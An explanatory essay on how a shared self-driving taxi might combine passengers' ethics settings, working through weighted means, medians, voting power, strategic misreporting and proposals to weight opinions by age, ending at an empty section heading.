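# Weighting people by age or by stated concern when combining ethical preferences for self-driving cars

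## The decision a shared self-driving car would have to make

The ethics setting in a self-driving car determines how the car weighs harm to its passengers against harm to people outside. Suppose three strangers share a driverless taxi whose setting runs from 0, which protects only the passengers, to 100, which protects only the people outside. A 20-year-old student wants 80, a 45-year-old nurse wants 50, and a 70-year-old retired man wants 10. The car can use only one setting, so the taxi company needs an aggregation rule, a procedure for turning several people's preferences into one decision. The company could count the three views equally, or it could weight them by age or by stated concern, which is how much each passenger says ethics matters to them.

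### The ethical knob

The best-known design for an ethics setting gives one person control. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagined a dial with three modes, which the passenger sets before any accident is foreseen. In egoistic mode the car always saves its passengers, even if pedestrians die. In altruistic mode it always sacrifices its passengers to save other people. In impartial mode every life counts the same and the car takes the course that kills fewer people. A standing presumption or a random draw breaks ties. The mode matters only when a passenger's life is at risk. If the choice is between several pedestrians and one passer-by, Contissa and colleagues think the car should minimise deaths.

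Three modes are enough only if the car's computer can predict with certainty who will die. In real traffic it can only estimate probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous knob. Its position, x, is the weight given to a passenger's life, and y = 1 − x is the weight given to the life of someone outside. (The 0-to-100 setting of the three strangers is 100 times y.) The car multiplies each weight by the chance of death and takes the course with the lower product. Suppose x is 0.6, swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger, and driving on has a 0.9 chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and driving on scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk falls to 0.7, driving on scores 0.28 and the car drives on, although it would still swerve with the knob at the impartial setting of 0.5.

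The model multiplies each score by the number of lives at risk. In this example, the three strangers share the car. Swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing each of them, and driving on has a 0.7 chance of killing one pedestrian. At the student's setting, the car swerves (0.30 for swerving, 0.56 for driving on). At the nurse's, it drives on (0.75 and 0.35), because three passengers are now at risk and only one pedestrian. At the retired man's, it drives on by a much wider margin. The company's choice of setting therefore determines whether the passengers or the pedestrian bear the risk.

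The trade-off also arises when no crash is imminent. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) compared ways for a car to plan its path that differ in whose risk they take into account. Balancing the risks of all road users reduced total risk the most, but slightly raised the car's own risk. In that work, engineers choose the balance without input from passengers.

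### Who should hold the knob

Some writers think passengers should have no say at all. Lin (2014), in *Here's a terrible idea*, argued that an adjustable setting only moves responsibility from the manufacturer to the customer. It may even make the customer's position worse, because a foreseeable injury caused by a setting the customer chose in advance may count as premeditated.

In a 2016 article, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that a mandatory setting would serve the collective interest. As Contissa and colleagues summarise the case, personal settings would lead to outcomes nobody wants, a mandatory setting that minimises the risk of harm is in everyone's considered interest, and cars should at least sometimes sacrifice their drivers to save a greater number. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) gives some support to the worry about personal settings. It reports that people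 approve of cars that sacrifice passengers to save more pedestrians but would themselves rather ride in a car that protects them.

In slides also titled *The Ethical Knob*, the knob's inventors, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, ask whether universal self-protection would produce a tragedy of the commons, in which individually sensible choices ruin a shared good, here road safety. They simulated 1,000 cars over 1,000 rounds of accidents, with each car's knob starting at random and shifting with experience. The population quickly became egoistic when selfish settings cost their owners little (in insurance premiums or fines, say), and it became altruistic when they cost a lot. These results are preliminary and the model's costs are invented, so they are weak evidence of how real passengers would behave. They do suggest that the case against personal settings depends partly on what a selfish setting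 costs the person who picks it.

The case for a personal setting rests partly on problems with the alternatives. If the state imposes an impartial setting, Contissa and colleagues expect many people to refuse to ride, which would lose whatever safety the cars offer. If manufacturers choose, competition for buyers will push them toward protecting passengers. The case is also legal. A driver who stays on course and kills a pedestrian to save her own life can often plead necessity, a defence that excuses harm done to escape grave danger. A programmer is in no danger and may not have that defence. Letting the passenger choose returns the decision to someone whose own life is at risk.

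Formosa (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings*, takes a middle position, arguing that the law should require default settings but leave the end user limited control. He draws on choice architecture, the study of how the presentation of options affects what people choose.

"The end user" and the passenger who turns the knob are both singular. Contissa and colleagues work through a case with four people in the car, but the other three count only as lives at risk. One knob position covers all four, and the model doesn't specify who chooses it. The researchers come closer to the problem in their slides, where they ask readers whether having children, friends or family on board would change how they set the knob. Even then, one person is choosing on behalf of the others. They also ask whether the car is its user's alter ego, entitled to the biases the law allows its user, or an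 impartial mediator between different people. A car with three strangers on board cannot be the alter ego of all of them.

The legal argument weakens in a shared car as well. Contissa and colleagues excuse the passenger's choice because the person who made it was in danger. If the company's rule combines 80, 50 and 10 into a number that none of the three passengers asked for, the people in danger didn't choose the setting, and the company that chose the rule was never at risk. A mandatory setting avoids this difficulty because the passengers have nothing to settle. Personal settings can't work in a shared car without an aggregation rule.

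### Weighting an opinion and weighting a life

Any such rule involves opinion weights, which are how much each person's preference counts in the aggregation. The knob's 0.6 and 0.4 are instead life weights, which determine how much harm to a person counts when the car compares outcomes.

Kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, is an example where both life weights and opinion weights could apply. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) describes an algorithm that weights patients when matching them with donors, using preferences collected in a survey. Those weights serve as life weights. The paper also suggests that future work might "privilege preferences expressed by domain experts and stakeholders", among them doctors, policy-makers and people in the exchange. That would add opinion weights, so a patient in the exchange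 could have both kinds.

In research on self-driving cars, life weights are usually part of each person's opinion. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) illustrates this with preference vectors, which are lists of numbers showing how much a person cares about each feature of an outcome. One imaginary voter has a positive number for sacrificing pedestrians and so favours passengers, while another has a negative number and favours pedestrians. Both have a negative number for the count of deaths, so both want fewer people to die. An opinion weight changes how much a voter's whole list affects the group's decision, without changing the numbers in it.

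The two kinds of weight are easy to confuse when the voters are also the people at risk, as they are in the taxi. Suppose the company doubles the student's vote because, at 20, she has the most life left to lose. That reason concerns how bad her death would be, so it supports a higher life weight. But she asked for 80, so doubling her vote moves the car toward protecting pedestrians and makes her more likely to die in a crash. If the company wanted to keep her alive, it would do better to double the vote of the retired man, whose 10 protects everyone in the car. Extra votes give extra protection only to people who vote for their own safety, and passengers in one car largely share the same danger anyway.

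A person's age can affect the decision both as a reason to give weight to their preferences and as a reason to spare them in a crash. An argument for sparing people because of their age does not by itself support giving weight to their preferences. In *The Ethical Knob*, age appears only as a reason for one user to change the setting, for instance to give more protection to a child on board, who has no say in the setting.

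### One ride or a whole fleet

The three strangers vote on one trip, but most research on voting and self-driving cars concerns surveys taken in advance to set a rule for every car. An early example, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), proposes collecting people's judgments on dilemmas, modeling each person's preferences from those judgments, and having the car apply the combined preferences when it meets a dilemma. The car then chooses the outcome that society, "as represented by the voters whose preferences were elicited", regards as least catastrophic.

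Doubling one person's vote can change what the taxi does that evening if only its passengers vote, but it has almost no effect in a survey of thousands. Doubling the vote of everyone under 30 in such a survey, however, might change the rule for the whole fleet. Passengers also vote on a risk they are about to take, while most survey respondents will never encounter the cars whose rule they helped write. But a vote among passengers leaves out everyone on the pavement, while a survey can include people who mainly walk.

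A fleet-wide rule also requires deciding who the voters are, which can give people unequal weights even if nobody proposed them. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose between two outcomes of an unavoidable crash. The paper treats each country as one voter, represented by 24 numbers that a model learned from its residents' answers. It excludes countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios or a poorly fitting model, which leaves 137 voters. This setup is meant for testing voting methods, not for running cars. A country that barely clears the threshold counts as much as the one with the most answers, so each of its respondents has far more weight.

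### What the law leaves open

Either kind of vote could choose only among lawful behaviours and could not make an unlawful one acceptable. Software researchers often describe this limit using a distinction from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which hard ethics covers the non-negotiable limits imposed by law, regulation and safety requirements, and soft ethics covers the choices that remain within those limits. Passengers' preferences belong to soft ethics, which *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (2024) calls "post-compliance ethics".

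It is not obvious whether an ethics setting is a safety matter or something people can choose. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists safety as a hard constraint and autonomy, privacy and fairness as soft values open to controlled trade-offs. On a strict reading, who bears the risk in a crash is a safety matter, so there is nothing to vote on. Contissa and colleagues read the law as leaving more room for choice, within limits. In their example, a passenger sets the value of his own life at 0.95 and a pedestrian's at 0.05, so his car would drive on and certainly kill the pedestrian rather than accept a 10 per cent chance of killing the passenger. They doubt that this would be lawful, and they leave the threshold of acceptable selfishness to each legal system. A manufacturer whose knob allowed an illegal setting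 would share the liability.

They think no jurisdiction would accept a programmer's decision to have a car kill several pedestrians to save one passenger, yet a passenger who makes the same choice may have an excuse. What the law leaves open therefore depends partly on who is choosing, and when a company's formula produces the setting for a shared car, it is unclear whether the passengers or the company chose it. Even if the law set a clear minimum, the company would have to decide when to apply it. If the minimum were 30, the company could raise the retired man's 10 to 30 before combining the votes, or combine them first and raise the result only if it was below 30. With an average, those two procedures can give different settings.

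### Existing proposals and current practice

A search found no published proposals that weight passengers' ethical preferences by age or by how important ethics appears to be to them. The closest match was a US patent application for taxis that strangers share, *Consensus Determination System for Autonomous Vehicle Shared Ride Conditions* (2024). It describes taking a weighted average of the passengers' wishes, with weights based on each passenger's relative status, place in the queue, length of ride or health condition. The claims give no numerical weights and no reasons for using these factors. They also cover other methods, including a majority vote, matching passengers who already agree, and a game whose winner decides for everyone. The car can work out a new consensus whenever someone gets in or out.

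All of this concerns the cabin's temperature, lighting, volume and music, and how much the passengers want to talk. The same method could combine ethics settings with hardly any change, but the reasons for the weights might not apply. Someone with a long ride has to live with the temperature for longer, which is a fair reason to give that person more say over it. A long ride also means longer exposure to the risk of a crash, so ride length has some relevance to ethics settings too, but weighting by it would give pedestrians no say. Letting the winner of a game choose the music is harmless, but few people would accept a game as a way to decide who gets hurt.

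Work on ethical preferences themselves is at an earlier stage. Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026) want software that learns a person's soft-ethics profile, stores it and applies it in situations the person has never faced. Such software could supply each user's preferences, which would then have to be combined. Autili and colleagues set out a research agenda for systems that negotiate among several people's ethical preferences while operating, with a drone as their running example. They write that current approaches typically fix ethics at the design stage, as rules or as a single chosen theory.

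That statement is about research and engineering practice in general and does not establish what every car on the road does. Some simulated cars do adapt to their passengers, within limits. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that learns how much a single passenger cares about speed, smooth acceleration and motion sickness. The weight on collision risk stays fixed at one half, whoever is in the car, and a separate safety check can override the plan. In tests on three invented passengers, each at three levels of susceptibility to motion sickness, the passengers' average emotion score improved in seven of the nine cases.

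Even there, comfort and ethics are not fully separate. The controller minimises a single total that includes both the passenger's preferences and the collision risk, so a passenger who cares a great deal about speed can still shift the balance between going faster and keeping a wider margin from other vehicles. Neither Mo and colleagues nor Autili and colleagues studied cars in service, so their work is consistent with no operator asking passengers for an ethics setting, but it cannot confirm this.

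## How a weight changes the result

The effect of an opinion weight depends on the aggregation rule. This example uses three new passengers, who are further apart in age than the student, the nurse and the retired man. A 10-year-old wants the setting at 90, a 40-year-old wants 50, and a 78-year-old wants 20. For the arithmetic, we assume the child has a vote.

### Mean, median and majority

The most familiar rule is the weighted mean. If the passengers want settings s₁, s₂ and s₃ and have weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, the car uses

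(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + w₃).

With equal weights, the mean is (90 + 50 + 20) ÷ 3, or 53.3. Suppose the company favours the young by using weights of 3:2:2, with the child first. The mean rises to 410 ÷ 7, or 58.6. Weights of 4:2:1 raise it to 68.6, and weights of 1:2:4 lower it to 38.6.

These differences can change who gets hurt. In the crash from the ethical knob example, swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing each of the three passengers, and driving on has a 0.7 chance of killing one pedestrian. At 53.3 or 58.6 the car drives on. At 68.6 it swerves, but only narrowly, because it chooses the lower score and swerving scores 0.47 while driving on scores 0.48.

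Under the mean, extra weight changes the result most when it goes to someone whose setting is far from the current mean. If a passenger's weight goes up by d, the mean moves by d × (the passenger's setting − the old mean) ÷ (the new total weight). Starting from equal weights, doubling the child's weight raises the mean by 9.2 points, while doubling the adult's lowers it by less than one point because the adult's setting of 50 is close to the mean of 53.3.

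The weighted median is the first setting, going from lowest to highest, at which the running total of the weights reaches half of all the weight. With 3:2:2 the total is 7, so half is 3.5. The running total is 2 at the oldest passenger's 20 and 4 at the adult's 50, so the median is 50, the same as with equal weights. With 4:2:1 the running total is 1 at 20, 3 at 50 and 7 at 90, so the median rises to 90.

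Weighted majority compares two options at a time, and an option wins if its supporters hold more than half the weight. With weights of 3:2:2, a setting of 50 beats 90 because the adult and the oldest passenger hold 4 of the 7 votes. It also beats 20, by 5 to 2. If each passenger always prefers whichever of two settings is closer to their own, the weighted median beats every other setting, barring exact ties, so the two rules agree here.

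| Weights (child : adult : oldest) | Weighted mean | Weighted median | Voting power under majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1:1 | 53.3 | 50 | equal |
| 3:2:2 | 58.6 | 50 | equal |
| 4:2:1 | 68.6 | 90 | the child decides alone |
| 1:2:4 | 38.6 | 20 | the oldest decides alone |

The median is also the same whether the company applies a legal minimum before or after combining the votes. With a minimum of 30 and equal weights, the mean is 56.7 if the company raises the oldest passenger's 20 to 30 first, and 53.3 if it applies the minimum afterwards. The median is 50 either way. Even with weights of 1:2:4, when the oldest passenger's vote determines the median, the result is 30 in both cases.

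### Voting power

The child can hold 3 of 7 votes and still gain no voting power. The usual measure of voting power is a count named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who used it in the 1960s to criticise weighted voting on county boards. The count covers every group of passengers that could vote together for a proposal. A passenger is decisive in a group if the group wins with that passenger and loses without them. A passenger's voting power is the number of groups in which they are decisive.

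With weights of 3 for the child and 2 each for the adult and the oldest passenger, a proposal needs 4 votes. No passenger has 4 alone, but any two together have at least 4. Each passenger is therefore decisive in the two pairs they belong to. Nobody is decisive when all three vote together, because any two would have been enough. So the child has a third of the power, despite having 43% of the weight.

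With weights of 4:2:1, the child wins alone because the other two have only 3 votes together. The child is decisive in all four groups that include the child, and the others are never decisive, so the adult's 2 votes have no effect on the result.

Under majority voting, a small weight can also give a passenger as much power as a large one. If three passengers had weights of 3:3:1, any two of them would have at least the 4 votes needed for a majority, so the oldest passenger's single vote would carry as much power as the child's three. A company that chose those weights to reduce the influence of older passengers would not reduce it at all. The same weights would reduce it under the mean, because each passenger's influence on the mean is always their share of the total weight.

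In a shared taxi, power can shift whenever somebody gets in. Suppose a child has a weight of 3, an adult and the oldest passenger have 2 each, and a fourth passenger joins with a weight of 1. A proposal now needs more than 4 of the 8 votes. The child is decisive in five groups, the adult and the oldest passenger in three each, and the newcomer in one. The child now has more power than the adult, although their weights haven't changed.

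These jumps mostly disappear in a survey of thousands of people who decide independently, where power follows weight closely. They return if everyone in an age group votes the same way, because the group then acts like one passenger with a very large weight. A group with 25% of the voters and double weight would hold 40% of the votes. If the remaining voters were also united, the group would lose every two-way contest against them.

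### Misreporting a setting

A passenger may be able to get a better result by misreporting, and this is easy under the mean. With equal weights, the adult can say 40 instead of 50, and the mean falls from 53.3 to exactly 50. If instead the oldest passenger says 0 rather than 20, the mean falls to 46.7.

If all three do this and keep adjusting their reports until nobody can gain by changing again, the weights can stop affecting the result. With equal weights, the child says 100, the adult 50 and the oldest passenger 0, and the car uses 50. With weights of 3:2:2, the car still uses 50, because the adult drops to 25 and cancels the child's extra weight. With 4:2:1, the adult can't fully cancel it even by saying 0. The oldest passenger also says 0, and the mean is 57.1, compared with 68.6 if everyone had reported honestly.

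This kind of exaggeration doesn't help under a median rule. With weights of 3:2:2 the median is 50, and the oldest passenger would like it lower. Saying 0 instead of 20 changes nothing, since 20 is already below the median. Saying anything above 50 raises the median, which is worse for that passenger. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin published the general result that nobody can gain from a median rule by giving a false favourite if preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when each person has a favourite setting and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. A weight of 3 works like three identical ballots, so the result also holds for a weighted median.

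The result extends to weighted preferences only as long as the weights stay fixed. A company can check a passenger's age against a document, but stated concern is self-reported, so a passenger can exaggerate it even if they report their preferred setting honestly.

### Averaging learned preferences

A setting between 0 and 100 leaves out much of what people disagree about, such as how many people would die, how old they are, and whether a pedestrian was crossing legally. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* accounts for these factors by learning a preference vector for each voter.

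The first step is to collect people's choices between crash outcomes. The data set, from the Moral Machine website, contains 18,254,285 of these comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. The model describes each outcome with 23 numbers: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, how many belong to each of 20 types (such as girls, elderly men, female doctors and dogs), and the total number of victims.

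The second step is to learn each voter's vector, β, from their answers. The model multiplies each feature of an outcome by the matching number in β and adds the results to get a score. The model also includes random noise, so a voter will sometimes choose the outcome with the lower score. The probability that a voter picks outcome X over outcome Z is Φ(β · (X − Z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 84%, and a difference of 3 gives 99.9%. A computer then looks for the β that makes the voter's actual answers most likely.

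The third step, summarisation, replaces all 1.3 million vectors with their unweighted mean. This has to happen in advance because a car in an emergency can't run a million models in the fraction of a second it has to decide.

In the last step, aggregation, the car uses the averaged vector to score the outcomes it faces and chooses the best one. It does this only if it has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle what to do.

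The choice of voting rule makes almost no difference in this fourth step. The paper proves that once the model has a single averaged vector, a wide class of rules will accept the same winner, including plurality (most first places wins) and the Borda count (points for each place in a ranking). *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) reached a similar result using other definitions of what makes one option better than another. All these rules are anonymous, meaning they ignore who holds which opinion. A designer who wanted to weight voters by age would most naturally do it in the third step, by taking a weighted mean of the vectors instead of a plain one.

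Each voter's learned vector is a rough estimate. In a simulation with 20 voters and 10 features, the learned vectors led to the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% after 100. Moral Machine voters each made only 14 comparisons, and the model has 23 features. The paper argues that much of the error cancels out in the average, which is plausible with a million voters. That would not happen with three people in a taxi, and giving one of them a large weight would magnify any error in that person's vector.

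### What a minority gets from an average

Averaging the vectors might seem to give every group influence in proportion to its size. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* shows that a minority gets less. The paper analyses a simplified population in which everyone in the majority has one vector and everyone in the minority has another. Both vectors have length 1, and each group's share of the population is its weight in the average. The question is how often the minority gets its way in disputed cases, where the two groups want different outcomes. The answer turns out to be a ratio of two angles:

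minority's share of disputes = (angle between the average and the majority) ÷ (angle between the minority and the majority).

A case with two features shows why. The majority's vector is an arrow pointing east, (1, 0), and the minority's is an arrow pointing north, (0, 1), 90 degrees away. Each scenario is also an arrow, equal to the first outcome's features minus the second's. A group prefers the first outcome if the scenario's arrow is within 90 degrees of the group's own. If scenarios point in all directions equally often, two groups whose arrows are A degrees apart disagree on A ÷ 180 of them, so these two groups disagree on half.

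If the minority is 25% of the population, the average is (0.75, 0.25), which points 18.4 degrees north of east. Its choice differs from the majority's in 18.4 ÷ 180, or 10.2%, of all scenarios, and matches the minority's in all of those. The two groups disagree in half of all scenarios, so the minority wins 10.2 out of every 50 disputes, or about 20.5%.

Doubling the minority's weight gives it 40% of the total. The average then points 33.7 degrees north of east, and the minority wins about 37.4% of disputes. The extra weight helps the minority a lot, but its share of wins is still smaller than its share of the weight.

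The shortfall grows as the groups move further apart. At 150 degrees, with no extra weight, the average is only 13.2 degrees from the majority's arrow, so the minority wins 13.2 ÷ 150, or about 8.8%, of disputes. Most of the minority's arrow points west, directly against the majority, which shortens the average without turning it. Only the direction of the average affects what the car does, and only the small part of the minority's arrow that points north changes that direction. At 180 degrees no part of it points north, so the minority wins no disputes.

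This is a possible argument for unequal weights, since extra weight could bring a minority back up to its proportional share. But the weight it needs depends on how much the groups disagree. By the same formula, a 25% minority needs about 1.24 times its normal weight to win a quarter of disputes at 90 degrees, and almost double at 150 degrees. A company that doubled the votes of a small age group would need to measure the disagreement to know whether it had corrected an imbalance or created one.

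The average still gives minorities more influence than some other rules do. If the two groups voted on each scenario by weighted majority, a group with 25% or even 40% of the weight would lose every dispute. The coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each number in the vectors separately, always gives the majority's vector in this simplified population. It resists misreporting by individuals, but in general a group acting together can still manipulate it. A lottery that picked one voter's vector at random would give the minority exactly its share on average.

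All of this assumes that people report their preferences honestly. If they don't, averaging is even worse for the minority. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average point in exactly the same direction as its own true preferences. In the 90-degree case, the minority's best report is its honest one, due north. The majority then reports an arrow pointing 19.5 degrees south of east. The southward part of that arrow cancels the minority's northward contribution, so the average points due east and the majority wins every dispute.

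Extra weight doesn't help with this. If the minority has double weight, the majority only needs to lean further, by 41.8 degrees. The paper proves that the majority wins every dispute in any equilibrium, meaning a state where neither group can gain by changing its report. An equilibrium may not exist if the groups are close in size and almost directly opposed. The proof uses group size only as weight in the average, so extra weight doesn't help a minority in equilibrium unless it gives the group at least half of the total weight.

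It is less certain how far these results apply to real voters. To misreport on this scale, people must know roughly how everyone else will answer, which seems unlikely for visitors to a website but more plausible for organised groups. Real age groups also contain a mix of views, and real crashes don't point in all directions equally often. If most disputes fell in the narrow range where the average sides with the minority, the minority would win far more than 20.5% of them. The paper argues that the basic problem remains in mixed groups, but the exact percentages apply only to the simplified case.

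### The length of a vector as a hidden weight

In that simplified population, every vector has length 1. When lengths differ, voters with longer vectors have more influence on the result. Voters with the vectors (0, 1) and (0, 3) would rank every pair of outcomes in the same order, because multiplying a vector by 3 triples every score and changes no ranking. But they have different effects when averaged with someone whose vector is (1, 0). The average with (0, 1) lies halfway between the two vectors, and each person wins half of their disputes. The average with (0, 3) lies 71.6 degrees from (1, 0), out of the 90 degrees between the two vectors, and the voter with (0, 3) wins about 80% of the disputes. Tripling a vector's length has the same effect as giving that voter an opinion weight of 3.

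This seems to happen in the model built on the Moral Machine data. The learning step assumes the same amount of random noise for everyone, so the model can represent a very consistent voter only with a longer vector. The published algorithm doesn't rescale the vectors before averaging them in the third step, so consistent voters influence the result more than erratic ones.

The effect can reverse a decision. Suppose the outcomes differ only in whether the car spares pedestrians or passengers. Two voters spare the pedestrians 84% of the time, which gives each a score of 1 in favour of pedestrians. A third voter spares the passengers 99.9% of the time, which gives a score of −3. The mean is −0.33, so the car spares the passengers, although two of the three voters usually spare the pedestrians.

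The model's designers did not intend this. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* says the ideal is to average the voters' probabilities, "giving equal importance to each voter". In the example, that would give pedestrians a 56% chance, so they would win. A voter's probability can't exceed 100%, which limits how far one person can pull the average. The designers had no simple formula for a vector that would reproduce the averaged probabilities, so they averaged scores instead, which have no upper limit.

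A vector's length may not measure consistency well with so few answers per voter. When a voter has made 14 comparisons and the model has 23 features, some vector will often fit all 14 answers perfectly. Making that vector longer always makes the answers look more likely, so no length is best, and the computed length would depend on when the search stopped. The paper mentions later work that treats all voters' vectors as draws from a common distribution, which improved predictions on the Moral Machine data. This should also limit the lengths, since a very long vector would be an unlikely draw.

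Some evidence suggests that hidden weights rarely changed the outcome in practice. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged vector picked the same winner as a Borda count over the voters' probabilities 98.2% of the time with two outcomes and 95.1% with ten. But both methods used the same learned vectors, and a voter with a short vector has probabilities close to 50%, and so has little influence under either method. The test therefore shows that averaging the scores adds few errors of its own, but not that all voters counted equally.

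Erratic answers may be guesses, which is a reason to give them less influence, as the hidden weight does. But consistency is a poor sign of careful thought, since someone who always picks the option that saves the passengers, without looking at anything else, will be perfectly consistent. The hidden weight could also interfere with a deliberate one. If people over 70 answered half as consistently as everyone else, and their vectors came out half as long, doubling their official weight would only give them the same influence as everyone else. Without official weights, the average would still weight people by age.

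The usual remedy is normalisation, or rescaling every vector to a common size before averaging. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) did this in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, a study of how the United States should allocate donor hearts. They asked 26 people from academic communities to compare possible results of the whole allocation system on six measures, including years of life gained per donor and survival on the waiting list. Each person answered about 40 questions on average, and the researchers learned one vector per person. They point out that rescaling a vector leaves its ranking of outcomes unchanged, and they standardise vectors in two ways, by making the numbers add up to 1 or by making the vector's length 1. In the average, life years gained had the largest weight, at 0.37, followed by survival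 on the waiting list, at 0.28.

Scaling each person's vector to add up to 1 or to have length 1 stops people from gaining influence by answering more consistently, but the two methods can give different averages. A person who cares about only one of two measures has the vector (1, 0), with length 1. A person who cares about both equally has (0.5, 0.5), which also adds up to 1 but has length 0.71. Their average is (0.75, 0.25), and by the ratio of angles the first person wins about 59% of their disputes. Zilberstein and colleagues report their average in the form that adds up to 1. If they also averaged the vectors in that form, people who cared mainly about one measure had somewhat more influence than people who cared about several. Giving every vector length 1 before averaging would remove that difference.

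Normalising vectors for a self-driving car would take more care. The heart-transplant researchers scored all six measures from 0 to 1, with higher being better, so no one's vector contains a negative number. Preference vectors for a car contain both positive and negative numbers, which can cancel out when added, so scaling each vector's numbers to add up to 1 would not work. Scaling each vector to length 1 would still work, but the result would depend on the units. If a model recorded victims' ages in decades instead of years, the number attached to age would be ten times larger in everyone's vector. After rescaling, the voters who care most about age would have less say over everything else.

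## Reasons for giving opinions more or less weight by age

A taxi company needs a reason to weight opinions, as well as a method. People have proposed several reasons for weighting them by age, nearly all with elections in mind. Young people have more of their lives ahead of them, and old people have more experience. Children's judgement is still developing, and a child in a car usually didn't choose to be there.

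### More years ahead

In 1970 Douglas Stewart proposed in *The New Republic* that everyone should lose the vote at retirement or at 70, whichever came first, because he thought the old don't have to live with the results of their votes. Van Parijs (1998), in *The Disfranchisement of the Elderly, and Other Attempts to Secure Intergenerational Justice*, looked for gentler ways to shift power toward the young. One of them gives everybody a vote, plus an extra vote for each 25 years they can still expect to live. Based on 1994 life expectancy in the United States, people would have three votes at 18, two from about 27 and one from about 55.

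Van Parijs points out that it matters a lot how much the weight changes from one age group to the next. The three strangers in the taxi are 20, 45 and 70, have an assumed 60, 35 and 15 years left, and want settings of 80, 50 and 10. The table applies several weighting schemes to them. One, which voters in a Swiss canton reportedly rejected, gives everyone under 60 an extra vote. A steeper one, which some advocates of age-weighting have suggested, gives six votes to people aged 18 to 27 and one fewer with each decade, down to a single vote from 68.

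| Scheme | Student : nurse : retired man | Weighted mean | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 1:1:1 | 46.7 | 50 |
| One extra vote under 60 | 2:2:1 | 54.0 | 50 |
| One extra vote per 25 years left | 3:2:1 | 58.3 | 50 |
| One extra vote per year left | 61:36:16 | 60.5 | 80 |
| Six votes, falling each decade | 6:4:1 | 62.7 | 80 |

The unequal schemes give similar means, but the last two give the student more than half of all the votes, so the median is her answer of 80. With that setting, the car in the crash described earlier swerves and puts all three passengers at risk. A weighting curve that would only shift the result somewhat in an election with millions of voters can let one passenger in a taxi decide the setting alone.

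Van Parijs himself supports age-weighting because of its consequences. He assumes that ageing electorates will push burdens such as pension costs and environmental damage onto younger people, and he wants voting rules that prevent this. This reason applies poorly to self-driving cars, because an ethics setting moves risk between passengers and pedestrians. That shifts a burden between generations only if one generation mostly rides and the other mostly walks.

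Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue more generally, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, that people's power in any decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. A person's stake is how much the options differ in their effect on that person's interests. On this view, citizens should have equal votes in national elections because their stakes are roughly equal, and a town should settle its own local affairs because outsiders have little at stake. If only one person has a stake, that person should decide alone.

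*Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?* (Angell, 2024) illustrates voting in proportion to stakes with the example of friends choosing a film. If they all care about the choice roughly equally, they should have equal votes, but if one of them has nightmares for days after watching romantic comedies, she should have a bigger say. Like Brighouse and Fleurbaey, Angell and Huseby want votes in proportion to stakes, but they think Brighouse and Fleurbaey's way of setting the weights faces serious objections, and they base their own on personal autonomy.

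Brighouse and Fleurbaey support their principle with a theorem. Take two options, x and y, and let Iᵢ(x) be how well person i's interests fare under x. Person i's voting weight is then

|f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|,

where f is a function that can give extra value to gains by people who are badly off. If everyone votes for their own interests, the option with the higher total of f always wins. The proof is short. The votes for an option add up to what its supporters would gain from it, and the votes against it add up to what its opponents would lose.

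In the earlier taxi crash, for example, swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing each passenger, and driving on has a 0.7 chance of killing the one pedestrian. Suppose the pedestrian is 30 and has 50 years left, and interests are measured in expected years of life. Swerving would take 30 years from the student, 17.5 from the nurse and 7.5 from the retired man, while driving on would take 35 from the pedestrian. If all four vote for their own survival and their votes are weighted by the years they stand to lose, driving on wins by 55 to 35. It also leads to fewer expected years of life lost.

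The choice of f can make the passengers' stakes in surviving fall more steeply with age. If every year of life counts equally, the stakes are in the ratio 4 : 2.3 : 1. If f is the square root of a person's total lifespan, which makes dying young especially bad, the ratio is about 5.2 : 2.6 : 1.

But the example also shows a problem with using this argument to weight passengers. If they all vote for their own survival, they vote the same way, so their relative weights don't affect the result. The weights matter only when passengers disagree, which in a shared car usually means that somebody is voting for something other than their own safety. The student does this with her setting of 80, which makes the car swerve. Her 30 votes are added to the pedestrian's 35, so swerving wins by 65 to 25 and loses 55 expected years of life instead of 35.

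Brighouse and Fleurbaey expect some people to vote for the general good and expect this to mostly help the better options, but here it hurts them.

As with doubling the student's vote earlier, her having more years to lose is a reason to give her life more weight, not to give her a greater say. (Whether cars should spare the young is a separate dispute.) The autonomy argument does support a greater say, since most of the future at risk is the student's and perhaps she should decide how to risk it. This argument would be convincing if she were the only one in danger, but her choice also commits two other passengers who are just as likely to die. It would also require giving pedestrians votes, since its principle is that everyone with a stake should have some power.

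### Years ahead and a fleet-wide rule

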